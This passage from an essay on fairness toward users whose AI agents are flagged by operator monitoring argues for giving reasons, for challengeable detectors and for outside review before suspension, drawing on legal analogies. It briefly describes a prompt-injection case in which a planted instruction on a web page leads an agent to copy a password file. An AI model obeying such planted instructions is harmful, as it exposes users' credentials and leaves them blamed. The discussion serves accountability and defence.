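Many agents work under a user's account, and an operator may respond to a flag by suspending the user, telling their employer or accusing them of misuse. The user is then in Lyra's position, and the agent is like the brother who had free access to the flat. The user may have caused the flag by typing a malicious request, or a web page may have caused it by hijacking the agent while the user was away.

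All four purposes of giving reasons now apply in full. A user told only that "our system detected suspicious activity" can't defend themselves, but a user told that the agent copied a password file at action 212 can point to the planted instruction it read at action 209. The explanation also has to match the accusation. Proof that the agent copied the file doesn't show that the user wanted it to, just as Michigan's MiDAS system could identify an overpayment but not an intention to cheat.

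*Harris* suggests a further safeguard, a chance to challenge the detector itself. A user can hardly do that if the operator publishes no false-positive rate, or publishes one measured on unrelated work. Even a pause that accuses nobody can make a user lose a day's work. Unless the law forbids it, UK banks have to tell customers why they are delaying a payment.

Telling the user may sometimes help an attacker, for example while the company is still tracing stolen passwords. Police seeking a warrant don't warn the suspect, but they do have to convince a judge who isn't part of the investigation. An operator could similarly require its monitoring team to show the evidence to someone outside the team before it suspends an account, and could give the user the reason once the danger has passed.
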